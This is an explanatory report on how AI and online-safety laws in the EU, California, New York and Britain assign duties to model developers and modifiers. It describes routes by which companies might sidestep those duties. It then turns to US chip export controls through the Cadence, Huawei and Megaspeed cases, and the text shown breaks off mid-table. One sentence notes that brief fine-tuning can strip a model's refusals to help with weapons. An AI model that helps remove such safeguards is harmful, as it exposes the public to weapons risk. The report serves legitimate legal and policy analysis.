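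The EU assigns most duties to the company that develops a model and brings it to market, with special rules for companies that rename or modify it. California assigns duties to the company that trained the model. In Britain, the Online Safety Act assigns its duties to whoever controls access to the service.

### Who is a provider under the EU AI Act

The AI Act places most duties on the "provider". Article 3(3) defines a provider as anyone who develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under their own name or trademark, whether or not they charge for it. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change this definition, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

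General-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots, are those that can do a wide range of tasks. Their providers must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, measured as floating-point operations (FLOP). Providers of such models must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026).

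The words "has one developed" cover outsourcing. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company that commissions a model from another company and markets it is the provider. A developer can't escape the duties by moving its engineers into a contractor. It also can't avoid them by keeping the model on its own servers, because the Commission counts offering the model through a chatbot, or using it internally in a way that is essential to a service for others, as placing it on the market.

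The definition fits a licensed model less well. If one company develops a model and another sells it under a new name, the seller has neither developed nor commissioned it, and the developer does not market it under its own name. Read literally, the definition could miss both. The Commission avoids this by treating the developer that first supplies the model to another company on the EU market as the provider of the model. The company that builds it into a product, such as a chatbot, may be the provider of that AI system, with separate duties.

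The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

### Developers that exclude the EU market

The Commission takes a similar approach when the developer supplies the model outside the EU. Suppose a Korean developer licenses a model to a Brazilian company, which builds it into an app and launches the app in Spain. The model then counts as being on the EU market, and the Korean developer is its provider even though it has never dealt with a European customer.

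The developer can prevent this by excluding distribution and use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", including use in products meant for the EU market. If the Brazilian company launches in Spain anyway, it becomes the provider of the model.

This rule makes sense for a developer that really wants to stay out of Europe, and it always leaves a company responsible for the duties. But that company may struggle to perform them, because it has to document a model it did not train and summarise training data it may never have seen.

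A developer could also misuse the exception by barring European sales in the licence and then accepting a share of the revenue from subscriptions that its licensee sells in Spain. The guidelines do not cover conduct that contradicts the licence, but an exclusion is hardly unequivocal if the developer accepts revenue from the sales it prohibits.

A partial exclusion probably doesn't qualify for the Commission's exception either, because the exception requires the developer to exclude European use of the model. Meta's licence for its Llama 4 models withholds the multimodal versions, which process images as well as text, from companies based in the EU, but it still lets Europeans use products that other companies build with those versions.

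### Modified models and the one-third line

A company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than one third of the compute that went into training the original.

The threshold is relative because retraining on the same data takes more compute for a larger model. Under a fixed threshold, the same change could exceed the limit for a large model but not for a small one.

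A modifier may not know how much compute the original model took to train, or be able to estimate it. The Commission then treats the modifier as a provider if the modification uses more than one third of a fixed threshold, which is the statutory 10²⁵ FLOP for models with systemic risk and the indicative 10²³ FLOP for other models. A developer that keeps its training compute secret can therefore cause customers who modify its model to become providers much sooner, if the original's compute was well above the threshold.

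A company that becomes a model's provider by modifying it need only cover the modification in its documentation, copyright policy and training summary. If the original model poses systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too, so the company must also notify the Commission within two weeks and assess and reduce systemic risks.

Few modifications reach the one-third compute threshold, as the Commission concedes. Below it, responsibility for the change itself is uncertain. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that the Act does not settle who must comply when another company modifies a model, and advises providers and licensees to settle this in their contracts. A contract can decide which company pays, but it can't make a company a provider if the Act doesn't treat it as one.

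Compute is also a poor measure of some dangerous changes. A company can weaken a model's refusals to help with weapons by training it briefly on a small set of examples, which takes far less than a third of the original compute. The one-third threshold is only indicative, so the Commission could still treat such a company as a provider for significantly changing the systemic risk. The European Commission's *General FAQ* makes this harder to predict, because it describes modifiers as providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they pass one third. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the Commission's AI Office also treats operational control as relevant in its newer answers.

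A developer might try to get around the compute threshold by having three companies retrain its model in turn, each using 30 percent of the original compute. The guidelines do not specify whether successive modifications by different companies add up. But they apply the threshold only to companies that are distinct from the original provider and do not act on its behalf. If the three companies act on the developer's behalf, the retraining counts as the developer's own, and the result is still the same model with the same provider.

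Whether a company acts for itself is a question of fact, and the Commission considers control of the weights an important factor. Many developers let customers fine-tune a model, that is, train it further on examples the customer supplies, without giving them the weights. The developer's servers adjust the model and keep the result. The developer may then be the modifier, even though the customer chose the examples.

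*Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) uses the word "avoision" for conduct that the Act technically permits but that defeats its aims. Three independent companies that stay just below the line could fit that description. The Commission could punish them only if it treated the line as a guide rather than a fixed limit.

### Renamed and modified high-risk systems

The AI Act has a separate rule for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Under Article 25, another company becomes the provider if it puts its name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market, or substantially modifies one. It also becomes the provider if it makes an ordinary system high-risk by changing its purpose, as a recruitment firm would by adapting a general chatbot to rank candidates.

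A modification is substantial if the original assessment of the system did not foresee it and it either affects compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or changes the purpose for which the system was assessed. Unlike the rule for models, this test does not depend on compute, so a company could make a substantial modification without retraining, for example by removing the step where a person reviews the system's decisions.

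The original provider stops being the provider of that system but must help the new provider. According to the European Commission's *Article 25*, this help includes, under the 2026 amendments, enough technical documentation to assess compliance, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing. A provider that has clearly ruled out high-risk use of its system does not have to give this help.

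Article 25 does not apply yet. The July 2026 law postponed the section that contains it, along with most other rules on high-risk systems, until 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and 2 August 2028 for safety components of products such as medical devices. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* attributes the delay to late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities.

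The rule works well if the new company is a real business. A manufacturer that sells a recruitment system under its own brand can't send an unsuccessful applicant or a regulator to a supplier not named on the product. But Article 25 does not require the new provider to be independent of the old one or able to pay a fine, so the rule works badly if the developer chose the new company because it has no assets. If a developer forms a small affiliate that puts its own name on the system, the affiliate becomes the provider and the developer keeps only a duty to cooperate.

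The clause on renaming also allows contracts to allocate the obligations differently. It is unclear whether such a contract binds the authorities or only determines which party must compensate the other. If it binds the authorities, two affiliates could assign the obligations to whichever of them faces weaker enforcement.

The 2026 amendments partly address the problem of affiliates. The AI Office now has exclusive power to supervise most AI systems built on a general-purpose model by the model's provider or by another company in the same undertaking, a term that in EU competition law covers a group acting as one business. For these systems, a developer cannot split supervision between Brussels and a national authority by putting its model in one subsidiary and its chatbot in another. This change does not make one subsidiary liable for the other.

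Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, proposes allocating duties along the AI value chain by principles that include control, foreseeability and benefit. Under this approach, a developer that keeps managing and profiting from a renamed system would have difficulty arguing that it is no longer responsible because the system carries an affiliate's trademark.

### Systems run outside the EU

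A company might also keep its AI system out of the EU and send only the results there. Article 2(1)(c) extends the Act to providers and deployers outside the EU if their system's output "is used in the Union". A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority.

Suppose a Dutch employer sends job applications to a contractor in Singapore, which ranks them with an AI system on a server there and returns a list of names. The contractor has not sold or used the system in Europe, but the EU AI Act covers it because the employer uses the ranking in Europe. Recital 22 of the Act gives a similar example and says the aim is "to prevent the circumvention of this Regulation".

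This provision depends on where the system's output is used, which is much harder to change than the location of a company or data centre. The Singapore contractor would have to give up its European customers to avoid it. However, the recital refers to output that is "intended to be used" in the EU, while the article requires only that someone uses it there. If a customer forwarded a report to its Paris office without warning the contractor, the article's wording would cover the contractor but the recital's would not. Courts may prefer the recital's narrower wording, since it would be unfair to hold a company responsible for a use it had no reason to expect.

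Article 2(1)(c) covers AI systems but does not mention models, so it does not by itself make the developer of the contractor's model a provider in the EU. It also gives European authorities little practical power over a company with no staff or assets in Europe, although they can still act against the European customer.

### Training as the test in California and New York

California's law on advanced AI, the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), took effect in January 2026. It defines a "frontier developer" by past training, as a person who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Large frontier developers have additional obligations, such as publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A developer is large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, according to DLA Piper (2025).

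Counting affiliates' revenue prevents a company with $2 billion in revenue from evading the law by starting its next training run in a new subsidiary with no revenue. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* warns that the affiliates might include major investors. The law defines an affiliate by control, so an investor with a large but passive stake should not count, although control can be difficult to prove.

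When a developer sells a model, its duties under SB 53 do not pass to the buyer. The seller still counts as a developer because it trained the model. A buyer that runs the model but has not trained one is not a frontier developer, even if it decides who uses the model and with what safeguards. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* notes that the law also does not impose downstream liability on developers. After a complete sale, SB 53's duties may therefore fall only on a company that no longer controls the model.

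Secure Privacy's *California SB 53 Frontier AI Transparency Act Explained* points out that the compute threshold includes later fine-tuning as well as the first training run. This stops a developer from avoiding the threshold by training a model with slightly less than 10²⁶ FLOP and completing it in a second stage. The better reading is that fine-tuning a frontier model does not by itself make someone a frontier developer, even though the model's total compute would always exceed the threshold, because the definition also requires that the person has used, or intends to use, that much compute.

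Under New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as Governor Kathy Hochul originally signed it in December 2025, a buyer took over a developer's status and duties if the developer transferred full intellectual property rights in a model, including the right to resell it, and kept none. That version applied to developers that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million on compute. A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* reports that it also covered some smaller models distilled from frontier models.

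That clause is no longer safe to rely on. It was part of the definition of a large developer, which an amendment signed on 27 March 2026 replaced with a revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The amended act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained a frontier model, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. New York modelled its amendment on California's definitions, which contain no rule for buyers. Unless a transfer clause survives elsewhere in the amended act, a buyer that has trained no models owes no duties as a developer.

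Even under the original clause, a seller could easily have chosen whether to keep its status as developer. The clause required a complete transfer of rights but did not require the buyer to be independent of the seller. A developer that wanted to keep its status could have retained one minor right, and one that wanted to lose it could have sold everything to a company run by friends.

Under the agreement described in the New York governor's approval memo for the RAISE Act, a developer reporting an incident with a model that an "unaffiliated third party" has modified may explain the limits of its own knowledge. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reproduces the passage, which implies that the original developer may still have to report after someone else has changed its model. The allowance doesn't cover models modified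 by an affiliate, which is fair, since a developer can usually find out what its own affiliate did.

### The corporate-form clause in SB 1047

None of these rules deals directly with a company that carries the duties on paper but has no money, but versions of an earlier California bill, SB 1047, did. They would have required courts to disregard corporate formalities and hold affiliated companies jointly liable if the companies had purposely and unreasonably structured themselves to limit or avoid liability, and if that structure would frustrate the recovery of penalties or damages, or the enforcement of an injunction.

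Courts can already pierce the corporate veil, but the standard varies from state to state. SB 1047 would have made avoiding liability under the law a sufficient reason to do so, though the word "unreasonably" in the bill left room for ordinary corporate planning. A developer would probably have been safe if it put a risky product in a properly insured subsidiary, but not if it put its only dangerous model in a company with $10,000 in the bank.

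The clause would have applied only to affiliated companies and required proof of purpose, so it would not have covered a sale to an independent buyer, even one with little money. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, mainly because it focused on the size and cost of models rather than on how people used them. SB 53 has no equivalent clause.

SB 1047 would also have treated some modifiers as developers. It set the threshold at fine-tuning that used at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and cost more than $10 million. For the smallest original models the bill covered, those just above 10²⁶ FLOP, the compute threshold was close to the European Commission's later threshold of one third of the original compute. It was stricter for larger models. A company that retrained a model of 10²⁷ FLOP would have reached it after using 3 percent of the original compute, whereas the Commission would allow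 33 percent.

### Control over who can use a service

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 requires online services to protect users from illegal content and children from harmful content. For a user-to-user service, where users can encounter each other's content, section 226 defines the provider as the entity that controls who can use the user-to-user part of the service, "and that entity alone". If no entity has that control but individuals do, those individuals are the provider.

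Under this test, the provider is whoever can open and close accounts, regardless of who built or owns the software or whose name is on it. A developer that sells its chatbot service to another company remains the provider until it gives up that power, and the buyer becomes the provider the same day. No one needs to compare the model before and after the sale.

For other services, Section 226 identifies the provider by other kinds of control. The provider of a search service is whoever controls the operations of the search engine, and the provider of a service generated by a machine is whoever controls the machine. These tests are harder to apply to AI. If one company runs the servers and another can change the weights at will, both could reasonably claim to control the machine, but the section allows for only one controlling entity.

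Naming one entity makes enforcement simpler, but a corporate group then knows which company to leave without assets. The act limits this risk elsewhere by letting Ofcom, the regulator, make a parent company jointly liable for a provider's failures in some cases. That power would be less useful against a former owner that kept only commercial ties.

The act's scope is narrower than its test. A service on which users publish chatbots for others to try is a user-to-user service, but a chatbot that only holds private conversations with one person at a time is not one just because a machine answers.

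### Company B under its own name, and after retraining

In the running example, suppose B launches a chatbot in the EU under its own brand, using the model it licenses from A. Suppose also that A trained the model with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, above the EU threshold for systemic risk.

B is the provider of the chatbot because it carries B's brand, so B must make sure users know they are dealing with a machine. A remains the provider of the model, even though A is in China and sells nothing in Europe, unless the licence clearly excluded the EU. In that case, B becomes the model's provider by launching there.

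Retraining can change this result, but B would first need A's permission because only A may update the weights. The threshold is one third of A's compute, or about 6.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If B neither knows nor can estimate A's compute, the threshold falls to one third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. The table assumes that the licence does not exclude the EU and that B retrains the model for itself.

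| What B does | Compute B uses | Provider of the model if B knows A's figure | Provider if B can't know or estimate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sells the model under its own name | None | A | A |
| Retrains it with 20 percent | 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP | A | B |
| Retrains it with 40 percent | 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP | B | B |

After the 20 percent retraining, B would therefore want A to disclose its figure, which would keep B below the threshold. A would then be the model's provider, but it is doubtful that A would have to answer for what B's retraining changed. After the 40 percent retraining, B has the full systemic-risk duties for a model whose original training data it may never have seen. The guidelines also leave open whether A must still answer for the original if only B's version reaches Europe.

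Retraining with 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP would take B about 117 days on the 400 chips that A does not use, running at the H100's theoretical top speed, and 8 × 10²⁴ would take twice as long. Real training runs are slower. If B also used A's 600 chips, or if A's engineers ran the job, B's claim to have retrained the model for itself would be weaker. If B was acting on A's behalf, the result is a new version of A's model, and A is its provider however much compute the retraining used. A's 40 percent shareholding does not decide whether B was acting for A, but it might make the Commission look more closely at who chose the training data.

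In California, neither company would be a frontier developer, because the model stays far below 10²⁶ FLOP even after the larger retraining. If A had used ten times as much compute, A would be a frontier developer, but on the better reading B still would not, because its own 40 percent would come to 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Neither B's branding nor a sale of all A's rights to B would change this.

In Britain the percentage of retraining is irrelevant too. If B's service lets users share content, the provider is whoever controls who can use the service. B is the provider if it opens and closes accounts as it sees fit, but A could be the provider if the licence lets A decide who has access.

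### Open weights and software that no one controls

A developer can also publish a model's weights for anyone to download. It then has no buyer or licensee to bind by contract, and it can't recall the copies. Anyone with enough chips can run the model, change it or remove its safeguards.

Under the EU's AI Act, a company that develops a model and uploads it to a public repository is still the provider, because it placed the model on the market. The repository's operator is not the provider. Providers of free and open-source models need not keep technical documentation or, if they are outside the EU, appoint a European representative. They must still adopt a copyright policy and summarise the training content. These exemptions do not cover models with systemic risk, such as A's, so A would still have to document its model after publishing it.

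The Commission also denies the open-source relief if the model's licence forbids commercial use or requires a further licence once a product has many users. It would presumably do the same if the licence barred Europeans, since it expects anyone interested to be able to obtain the model. A developer would then have to choose between excluding the EU market and claiming the relief.

These duties fall on the developer around the time of release and do little about what someone else does with a copy two years later. EU legislators acknowledged this in 2026 when they banned AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent. Under that ban, a provider must correct observed misuse only as far as is reasonable, taking into account whether it released the system openly or kept control of it through a website.

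In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), an American appeals court decided how far sanctions can reach software that nobody controls. The case concerned Tornado Cash, a set of programs on the Ethereum blockchain that mix users' cryptocurrency so that outsiders can't trace it. In 2020 its developers permanently gave up the ability to change or remove the central programs, which kept running for anyone who sent them money. The Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash in 2022 because North Korean hackers had laundered stolen money through it, and six users sued.

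The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, ruled for the users. The sanctions statute lets the president block property in which a foreign person has an interest. The court held that property must be something that can be owned, and that nobody owned these programs because nobody could alter them or keep others from using them. It also rejected the Treasury's argument that they were contracts or services, because a contract needs another party and the programs were tools that performed a task without human effort. The court left it to Congress to update the statute. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

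The ruling would only partly help a developer that published a model's weights. The programs in *Van Loon* ran by themselves on a public network, while a model does not run until someone loads it onto chips. Each copy therefore has an operator, who can delete it, alter it or refuse to let others use it, and who may be subject to sanctions or chip controls. The developer may also keep copyright or a trademark in the model, which is property in the ordinary sense. The court confined its ruling to programs that no one could change, whereas a company can change a model it offers through its own servers.

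The developers of uncontrolled software can still be liable for their own conduct. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Roman Storm, a founder of Tornado Cash, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. The jury could not agree whether he had conspired to violate sanctions.

If A published its weights, B would no longer need a licence from A, and a regulator could not treat B's use of the model as proof that A directs B, because thousands of unrelated companies might be using the same model. Publication would not change A's 40 percent stake or its 600 chips. Since companies would still need computing power to run the model or train its successor, the rules on chips would become the main restriction on both A and B.

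## Evidence of who the real operator is

Several results for Company B depend on facts outsiders can't easily see, such as whether the former chief engineer holds his shares for A and whose instructions B's engineers follow. A and B know the answers and may have reason to hide them. Suppliers therefore have to look for signs of the real operator, the person who decides how to use a model or computing cluster, regardless of the documents.

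American investigators have had to establish who the real operator was in three cases. Cadence, a maker of chip-design tools, agreed to plead guilty in 2025, and a jury convicted Huawei in November 2026. Megaspeed is still under investigation.

### What a supplier is taken to know

Many chip controls, such as the 2023 headquarters control, apply only if the supplier has "knowledge" of a forbidden user or use, which includes awareness of a high probability that one is involved. According to BIS's *Order Relating to Cadence Design Systems*, BIS may infer that awareness if a person consciously disregarded known facts or deliberately avoided learning them.

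Suppose a distributor gets an order for 500 H100s from a new company in Singapore, and the deposit arrives from a bank account in Shenzhen. If the distributor decides not to ask whose account it is, BIS can treat it as knowing the likely answer. If the distributor asks, gets a convincing but false explanation and has no other reason for doubt, it probably lacks knowledge.

The November 2026 rule on data centres goes further, because BIS presumes knowledge if a data centre does not tell the supplier about its customers. Holland & Knight explain that, under Note 3 to section 744.24, the supplier must be able to produce what it learned about the data centre's customer checks, and that the presumption applies whether the data centre can't or won't help. The supplier therefore faces the same presumption whether the data centre never asked its customers who owned them or is hiding that information.

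The rule also limits an exemption for foreign products with a small share of American content. A manufacturer that builds controlled chips into its own servers abroad can't rely on that exemption if it has reason to know, at any point in the chain, that somebody will use the servers in a way the section restricts.

This puts the duty to inquire on companies that are often far from the user. In the running example, the chip seller deals with the Malaysian data centre, the data centre deals with B, and B deals with A. Each company knows the next one, and the seller depends on the information the others pass back. The presumption gives the data centre a strong reason to answer, since it may not get its chips otherwise, but the answer could still be false.

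### The 2025 rule for chip foundries

BIS had already used a presumption for foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs. In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights found a chip made by the Taiwanese foundry TSMC inside a Huawei AI processor, although TSMC could not lawfully supply Huawei. Press reports traced the order to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that was not on the Entity List at the time. Sophgo denied any business with Huawei. A foundry can inspect a design but can't tell from it who will end up with the chips.

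BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), published that January, aims to prevent such diversion to China. When a foundry or packaging company wants to export certain advanced logic chips, BIS presumes that they belong to the controlled category of powerful AI chips. BIS (2026) summarises three ways to overcome the presumption, which involve a designer that BIS has approved, a packaging company that BIS has approved, or an "authorized" designer that meets criteria in the rule. These give the foundry firmer evidence than a customer's assurance.

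The November 2026 rule narrowed these ways out. It also requires a licence for transfers of certain advanced chips anywhere in the world if the designer is neither approved nor authorised. Holland & Knight point out that designers headquartered outside Taiwan and certain groups of countries, including those in Israel, can't qualify as authorised. An Israeli designer with no connection to China must therefore get BIS's approval or expect delays. A presumption saves BIS from having to prove who is behind an order, but it also burdens some innocent companies.

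### Cadence: a university under another name

Cadence Design Systems sells software and hardware for designing chips. From 2002, its Chinese subsidiary supplied Central South CAD Center (CSCC), an alias for the National University of Defense Technology, which answers to China's Central Military Commission. In February 2015, BIS put the university on the Entity List for using American components in supercomputers that BIS believed supported nuclear weapons work. The subsidiary kept supplying the university under the alias until September 2020.

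BIS's order describes what connected the two:

- Cadence's customer database gave CSCC's address as 54 Beiya Road in Changsha, which does not exist. The university's campus includes 54 Deya Road.
- Cadence invited CSCC staff to training abroad in letters addressed to the university's School of Computer, which stated that the university would pay their expenses. It also sent CSCC documents to a researcher's university email account.
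- Engineers working for the subsidiary supervised the installation of equipment at the university's north gate. One technician described the site he visited as a military campus.
- Credit staff had reviewed CSCC since 2011 without ever seeing its accounts. In April 2020 a credit manager reported that there was nothing about the company in English, and that a colleague had found nothing in Chinese. Cadence exported another $15.6 million of goods to it afterwards.

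Most of these facts could have an innocent explanation on their own. Universities found companies and share staff and buildings with them, and a clerk can mistype a street name. An email from May 2015 is much harder to explain innocently. In it, the head of sales in China told colleagues to write the customer's English name as CSCC and to use the university's name only in Chinese characters, because the subject was too sensitive.

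Knowledge about the customer was also spread across the company. According to the US Department of Justice's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million*, employees in China hid the customer's identity from Cadence's export compliance staff. But a vice president for the Asia-Pacific region had written in a 2016 email that CSCC designed chips for the TianHe supercomputer, the project for which BIS had listed the university. Nobody seems to have connected his email with the credit manager's doubts and the technicians' visits. BIS held the company responsible for all of it.

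In January 2019, Cadence asked CSCC for a letter confirming that no prohibited user was involved. Such a letter is weak evidence because it comes from the customer, who may have something to hide.

#### The move to Phytium

Cadence's American lawyers froze the CSCC account in September 2020, after a change in the rules on military users led them to check customers more closely. Cadence then agreed to transfer CSCC's contracts to Phytium, a Chinese chip designer that BIS had not yet listed.

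The evidence of a connection again came from Cadence's own records. Some CSCC employees used Phytium email addresses, and some of the subsidiary's contracts with CSCC had named Phytium as the party. An engineering director said he would move the account to Phytium in the database and replace the CSCC contacts, and that many of the Phytium contacts were currently under CSCC. In January 2021 a manager called the two companies "the same customer" but still had to prepare an audit letter for each, and attached both letters to a single email to one person.

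Although Phytium was not on the Entity List, BIS relied on General Prohibition Ten against Cadence. This rule bans dealing in items that a person knows to be connected with a past violation. Because the software had reached the university illegally, Cadence could not lawfully pass it on to Phytium. In a reorganisation, this rule can matter more than who owns the new company, because even an independent buyer can't lawfully take over chips that it knows a restricted developer obtained illegally.

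Cadence stopped the transfers in February 2021 and froze Phytium's account on 31 March, about a week before BIS listed Phytium. In July 2025 it agreed to plead guilty to conspiracy, subject to a judge's approval. The criminal penalties were nearly $118 million, and BIS's civil penalty was $95.3 million. Prosecutors and BIS each credited part of what Cadence paid the other, so the total was more than $140 million. That is about three times the $45.3 million value of the 56 transactions in which BIS charged Cadence with supplying CSCC.

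### Huawei and Skycom: a sale to a friendly holder

Cadence had evidence of who the real operator was in its files and did not act on it. Huawei's banks had to ask Huawei, which gave them a false answer.

Skycom was a Hong Kong company that worked mainly in Iran. In November 2007, a Huawei subsidiary transferred its Skycom shares to another company, Canicula Holdings. The US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2020) charged that Canicula was "purportedly a third party" but that Huawei controlled it. When Reuters reported on Skycom's Iranian business and its links to Huawei in 2012 and 2013, the banks made inquiries. At a meeting in Hong Kong in August 2013, Huawei's chief financial officer, Meng Wanzhou, told a bank executive that Huawei had sold all its Skycom shares and that Skycom was a business partner.

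Meng accepted in 2021 that these statements were untrue. The statement of facts in her *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* with the US Department of Justice describes how Huawei ran Skycom after the transfer. Skycom's directors and its manager in Iran were Huawei employees. Its staff used huawei.com email addresses and believed they worked for Huawei. Huawei employees negotiated its contracts with a British firm that supplied engineers, and Huawei paid that firm at least $7.5 million from Skycom's bank accounts. An internal Huawei document from August 2012 listed Skycom among "other Huawei subsidiaries".

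Meng made these admissions under a deal that led the government to drop her case. Huawei itself pleaded not guilty. In July 2025, Judge Ann Donnelly let the charges go to trial, ruling that prosecutors had adequately alleged that Skycom operated as Huawei's Iranian subsidiary, according to Business Standard's *US judge rules Huawei to face criminal charges over tech theft*. Prosecutors showed the jury Meng's statement. The defence argued that the banks already knew about the Iranian business and had competed to have Huawei as a customer anyway, according to International Business Times UK's *Huawei Supplied Cameras That Helped Iran Monitor Protests* (2026).

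On 24 November 2026 the jury convicted Huawei on 10 of 12 counts, including bank fraud, and acquitted it of racketeering and conspiring to obstruct justice (The Korea Times' *Chinese tech giant Huawei is guilty of conspiracy to steal trade secrets* (2026)). The convictions also covered sanctions violations, and Huawei's lawyer said it would appeal. TelecomTV's *Huawei convicted of fraud, IP theft, but not organised crime* gives the sentencing date as 14 September 2027. Juries don't explain their findings, but it is hard to see how this one could have convicted on the Iran-related counts without accepting that Huawei directed Skycom.

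Someone who checked only Skycom's shareholders after 2007 would have found a new owner. The directors, mailboxes and payments showed that the business had not changed hands in practice, but few outsiders could see the mailboxes or payments. The bank whose executive met Meng kept Huawei as a customer after her presentation. The verdict came nineteen years after the share transfer, so criminal proof comes much too late to stop a supply of chips. That helps explain why BIS uses presumptions and listings, which need less evidence.

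### Megaspeed's records and the allegations against it

Megaspeed is a Singapore company that rents out computing power. American authorities began investigating it in 2024 over suspected diversion of AI chips to China, but nobody has publicly charged it with an offence.

#### What the filings show

According to business filings that Reuters examined, as reported in Khaleej Times' *What is Megaspeed?* (2026), the company has existed since 2015, originally as 7Road International, and took the name Megaspeed International in March 2023. Swiftdata, a Singapore company formed in October 2023, owns all of it. Two Singapore citizens are the only listed officers of both companies, and one of them became a director of Swiftdata on 31 October 2023 and of Megaspeed less than two weeks later. The article adds, citing media reports, that managing director Alice Huang stepped down the same month, after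 eight months in the post.

Megaspeed's assets then rose from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, and its revenue from nothing to $294 million. Its cash flow statement shows only $844,555 going to investing activities in 2024, so it probably acquired most of those assets on credit or with somebody else's money.

Part of Megaspeed's financing is linked to Alibaba. Filings show that Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions, has a security interest in Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, which had assets of about $2.14 billion at the end of 2024. According to *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026), the Financial Times reported that Apex made a loan in 2024 and that Speedmatrix pledged its entire business as collateral.

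A lender with such a pledge can usually take over the assets if the borrower defaults. This gives the lender influence, but banks lend on similar terms to companies they don't run. This loan is unusual because the lender belonged to a Chinese technology group that the chip rules prevent from buying the same hardware freely.

#### What is alleged

The New York Times reported that Megaspeed had used its Malaysian subsidiary to buy nearly $2 billion of Nvidia's most advanced chips, according to International Business Times' *Megaspeed International*. Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* relays the newspaper's account that 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company with state investors, created Megaspeed as an offshore unit in 2023. The filings date the company to 2015, so 2023 is when its name and owner changed, but the old name does support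 the connection with 7Road.

Megaspeed is suspected of two things, which call for different evidence. The first is sending chips to China, which would have needed a licence. An inspector can test this by comparing serial numbers in the data centre with the sales records. The second is giving Chinese companies hidden access to chips in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, as Ekonomist's *Nvidia'daki "casusluk" depremi büyüyor* reports. In that case every chip could be in its proper rack, and only contracts, payments and login records would show who was using it. Most companies thought such rentals were lawful until BIS announced its reading of the 2023 control.

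Megaspeed says its business is lawful and complies with US export controls, and it has hired outside lawyers to run an internal investigation. Nvidia denied that Megaspeed had any ties to China, according to Shilov. However, Nvidia had to answer a Commerce Department request for its Megaspeed sales records in May 2025 and put Megaspeed on its internal "no sell" list the next month, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026).

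Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has publicly questioned whether Nvidia knew its customer, and described the buyers as obvious pass-through shell companies. *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that Nvidia has since formed a committee to oversee export compliance. Whether Nvidia had "knowledge" in the legal sense would depend on what it could see at the time. When a buyer's assets grow about ninetyfold in a year, there is reason to ask who is paying, though many cloud companies were growing fast in 2024.

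#### The inspection and the open inquiries

American and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed in person in June 2025 and interviewed Alice Huang, according to The News International's *Singapore doubles down on Megaspeed investigation*. The inspection did not settle the matter, and the governments have continued to investigate. The interview took place about 19 months after Huang had reportedly stopped being managing director, and Megaspeed says she left the company in August 2025. Her exact role in between is unclear, but the list of officers evidently did not show everyone who worked there.

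On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List, with a presumption that it will refuse licences. Fakti.bg's *Nvidia scandal widens* lists Apex, Speedmatrix and Megaspeed's owner, Swiftdata, among the seven. With the Affiliates Rule suspended, listing Megaspeed alone would not have covered its parent or its subsidiary. Alibaba calls the listing of Apex a mistake, says Apex never diverted restricted chips and plans to challenge the decision. A listing is a judgement about risk and does not establish that any of the seven broke the law.

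Commentators disagree about how much the listing adds. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations pointed out that the entries lack a designation that extends controls to more foreign-made goods, and argued that they would hardly affect Megaspeed's purchases of chips made in Taiwan. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* counters that another rule already covers advanced chips wherever they are made, so the presumption of refusal should still have an effect.

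Three countries now have open inquiries:

| Country | What officials are investigating | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Whether Megaspeed diverted chips in breach of export controls | The Justice Department leads a criminal investigation; no public charges |
| Singapore | Whether Megaspeed broke Singapore's own laws | Continuing; police released Alice Huang because they found no basis for prosecuting her |
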